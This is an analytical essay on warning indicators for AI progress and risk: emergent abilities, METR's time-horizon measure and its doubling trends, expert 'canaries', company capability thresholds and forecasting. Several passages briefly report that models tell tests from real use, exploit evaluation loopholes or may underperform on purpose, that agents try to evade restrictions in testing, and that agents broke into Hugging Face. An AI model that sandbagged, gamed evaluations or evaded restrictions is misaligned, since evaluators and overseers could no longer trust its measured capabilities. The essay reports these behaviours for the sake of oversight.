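Accuracy per digit rises by ten points with each row. The score for ten-digit answers stays near zero for three rows and then climbs steeply, so someone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the performance curves became smooth. They also gave the smaller models many more questions and found that these models, which had scored zero on a shorter test, did better than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

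The dispute is unresolved. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as a partial explanation, but they pointed out that some jumps occurred in classification tasks, which have no long answers to get partly right. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that some abilities appear abruptly even under smooth measures, once a model's training error has fallen far enough.

A total with one wrong digit is useless to a bookkeeper, so the jump in addition was real on the measure that matters to users. Accuracy per digit would still have been a good warning indicator, since it rises well before accuracy on whole answers does. But Schaeffer and colleagues identified this measure after the jump, for an ability everybody already knew about. To anticipate the next jump, an analyst has to work out which ability to watch and which smooth measure underlies it, which is another specification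 search, but without a known answer to check the results against.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closest to the indicators economists use, because it has a precise definition and a published record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

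METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks about six times each and fits a curve:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = α − β log₂(t)

P is the chance that the agent succeeds and t is the length of the task in minutes. At P = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). With invented values of 5 for α and 0.6 for β, the horizon is about 320 minutes. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of 65 minutes, so a system with a "five-hour" horizon may be fairly dependable only on tasks of up to about an hour.

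The main result, how quickly the horizon doubles, depends on where the fit begins. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228 and compared the trends.

| Fit starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon after another year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

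The last column is a calculation from METR's figures, not a METR forecast. It starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025 and which had a 320-minute horizon on the new tasks. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time, while the change of tasks shortens it by about a fifth. People can therefore quote very different rates from the same plot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which matches the fit from 2023, but METR's first published figure was seven months.

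The later starting dates may be better if progress really did speed up, but they rely on fewer models, and METR has only 11 leading models on the new tasks.

An official might adopt one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest, which is AI being able to complete a software project lasting several weeks without help. Two working weeks is 80 hours, or 15 times Opus 4.5's horizon, which would take 3.9 doublings to reach. The trigger date would be November 2026 on the fastest trend, April 2027 on the middle one and about New Year 2028 on the slowest.

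Errors in the horizon also move the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that would move the trigger by about five months either way. Part of the uncertainty comes from the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

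METR's time-horizon estimates are also subject to revision, a problem Edge and Meisenzahl studied in credit gaps. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent.

Equal jumps on the plot do not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems, allowing the difficulty of tasks for AI to rise unevenly with the time they take people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while the next tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger one. The plot's rapid climb through the 2-to-30-minute range may have looked more like a jump than it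 was. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth, and when they plotted a plain measure of ability without converting it into time, the curve was almost identical to METR's.

By the spring of 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, has carried a notice since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It also cautions against treating the page as a complete record of the most capable models. In August it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no measurement. As the three trends in the table diverged, the tasks could no longer show which one the models were following.

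Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's replacement on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

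Naam's main complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) is the gap between tidy tasks and real work. He extrapolated METR's measure to September 2026 using another capability index and got an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Company data on real research work implied horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so his extrapolation was 133 and 177 times too high by those measures. METR already says that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work and that agents do worse on messy ones, so Naam's figures are better evidence against careless extrapolation than against the measurements. They still matter for a warning indicator, because an official would expect the automation of research to be close from the benchmark but not from the company data. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so it is hard to say whether its models show the same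 gap.

### Indicators that come from causes

If past surprises are poor evidence, researchers can start instead from how a future event would have to come about. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) start with an event, such as AI that could do every task better than people, and have experts list milestones on the way to it. The experts then draw a graph with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The milestones with arrows to many others are the warning signs, called canaries after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

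Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses every day, and the organisers can turn each limit into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone also recommend including psychologists and specialists in animal cognition, because they know the order in which mental abilities develop in living things.

This method cuts the number of candidates, which helps against lucky matches. It also makes claims that can be checked before the final event. If the graph makes milestone A necessary for milestone B, and a system achieves B without A, the graph is wrong. But the graph records what experts believe, and a review of 95 predictions about AI, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts did no better than other people. Hindsight can also affect the choice of examples. To show that some advances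 unlock many others, Cremer and Whittlestone cite musical protolanguage, which is thought to have prepared the way for grammar, and the training methods behind modern image recognition. Both are known cases in which progress followed. The method, which they call a prototype, would also need to be tested on its equivalent of calm periods, the milestones that experts once thought would unlock everything but that led nowhere.

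Companies take a similar approach when they set capability thresholds. They begin with a threat model, which describes how somebody could cause a disaster and what obstacle would stop them. The threshold is the point at which an AI could get the person past that obstacle. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for example by giving real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. It has "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new routes. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well.

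In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary. They also report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a lax threshold for a warning indicator, because the company acts on the possibility of danger and accepts some false alarms.

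Threat models do not need past disasters, so the small number of surprises does not count against them. But they cover only the routes someone has thought of, and they depend on tests that are getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. If a model does badly on purpose, or a test has a loophole, a threshold can look uncrossed when it has been crossed.

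### Forecasts that resolve within months

Disasters are rare, but benchmark results and new models arrive every few weeks, so forecasters can quickly check their predictions about them. On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported that these numbers already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Her forecast had been close to the slowest of the three trends. Greenblatt's post, about half a year earlier, discussed arguments that had implied much more progress than occurred.

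With enough forecasts like these, readers can measure how good a forecaster is without waiting for disasters. Ranges like Cotra's should contain the true answer 60 percent of the time. With fifty independent forecasts, readers could estimate the actual rate to within about 14 percentage points, but with four they could estimate it only to within 48. The forecasts are not independent, because most of them depend on the same underlying trend. If the correlation between any two were 0.2, the formula for clustered samples implies that fifty forecasts would provide about as much information as five independent ones.

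Skill at such questions may also not carry over to other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that a forecaster can be well calibrated about next year's test scores but poorly calibrated about when AGI will arrive. The skill may carry over even less to harmful incidents, since someone who perfectly forecast the time horizon in July 2026 would not have known from it whether a particular group of agents was about to break into Hugging Face.

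Near misses could help test warning indicators for AI incidents, much as benchmark forecasts do for AI capability. A developer that records every time an agent tries to get around a restriction in testing will have far more cases than one that records only break-ins, and it can also count the weeks with no attempts. This suggestion is based on analogy, and it assumes that small evasions have the same causes as serious ones.

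### When a missed warning costs far more than a false one

Some people accept that AI indicators are weak but want officials to act on them anyway, because a missed catastrophe would be much worse than a false alarm. Under the earlier rule, an official who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should act whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds about 0.1 percent.

This argument supports precaution more than it supports the indicators. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in a given year is 1 percent, and an indicator gives a signal in 60 percent of the years before an incident and 30 percent of calm years. A signal raises the chance to about 2 percent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.6 percent. An official who should take precautions whenever the chance is above 0.1 percent should take them in both cases. The indicator changes the decision only if a miss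 is between about 50 and 173 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, even a signal doesn't justify precautions, and above it, precautions are justified every year.

Precautions also have downsides. Sarma and colleagues say that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones, hold back open-source development and block defensive uses of AI. These harms are spread out and harder to notice than a disaster. They also warn that the argument that a disaster would be much worse than unnecessary precautions can, taken far enough, justify almost any amount of spending. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

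Weak indicators can justify actions that take little effort, such as reviewing a plan. Stopping a training run or banning a product is more disruptive and needs stronger evidence.

### RAND's indicators and the argument over trip wires

Sarma and colleagues use indicators in roughly this way. Their report proposes tracking five areas, each tied to a question on which experts disagree. Large language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

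| Area | What to monitor | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests designed to defeat memorisation | Whether current methods have a basic limit |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Economic value | Productivity, depth of adoption | How far economic change lags behind ability |
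| Spending on computing | Cost of training runs, and whether more computing still improves models | Whether returns are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | When knowledge turns into the ability to act |

The table gives no thresholds. Sarma and colleagues caution against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They say thresholds are hard to define beforehand, people argue about what a crossing means when it happens, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones.

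One entry in the table is already out of date. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own, but the Hugging Face break-in followed in July. They consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, but they think companies are best placed to measure it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to measure it, made with unusual access. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so other researchers can't check the result.

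Others want firm triggers. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued for "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay the model if they are not. The same year, the French non-profit SaferAI criticised Anthropic for replacing precise thresholds with looser descriptions when it revised its safety policy. SaferAI worried that a company could interpret a loose threshold generously once a model was close to it.

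The history that Sarma and colleagues cite is consistent with both views. Policy may have stayed the same after each milestone because the milestones were not worth reacting to, or because nobody had promised in advance to react. A written threshold at least has a design date, so outsiders can check later whether a system crossed it and whether the developer did what it had said it would. A vague threshold can't fail such a check, just as a warning with no time window for the crisis can't be counted as a false alarm.

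The two sides disagree less than the phrase "trip wire" suggests, because the RAND report's own summary recommends concrete triggers. Besides the software project lasting several weeks, it suggests the point at which AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Crossing either one would require officials to reassess plans that assume slow progress, without committing them to a particular response. That suits indicators as weak as these, since a needless reassessment does little harm. Someone still has to specify beforehand how to measure the share of research that AI has automated, and the companies currently hold most of the data.
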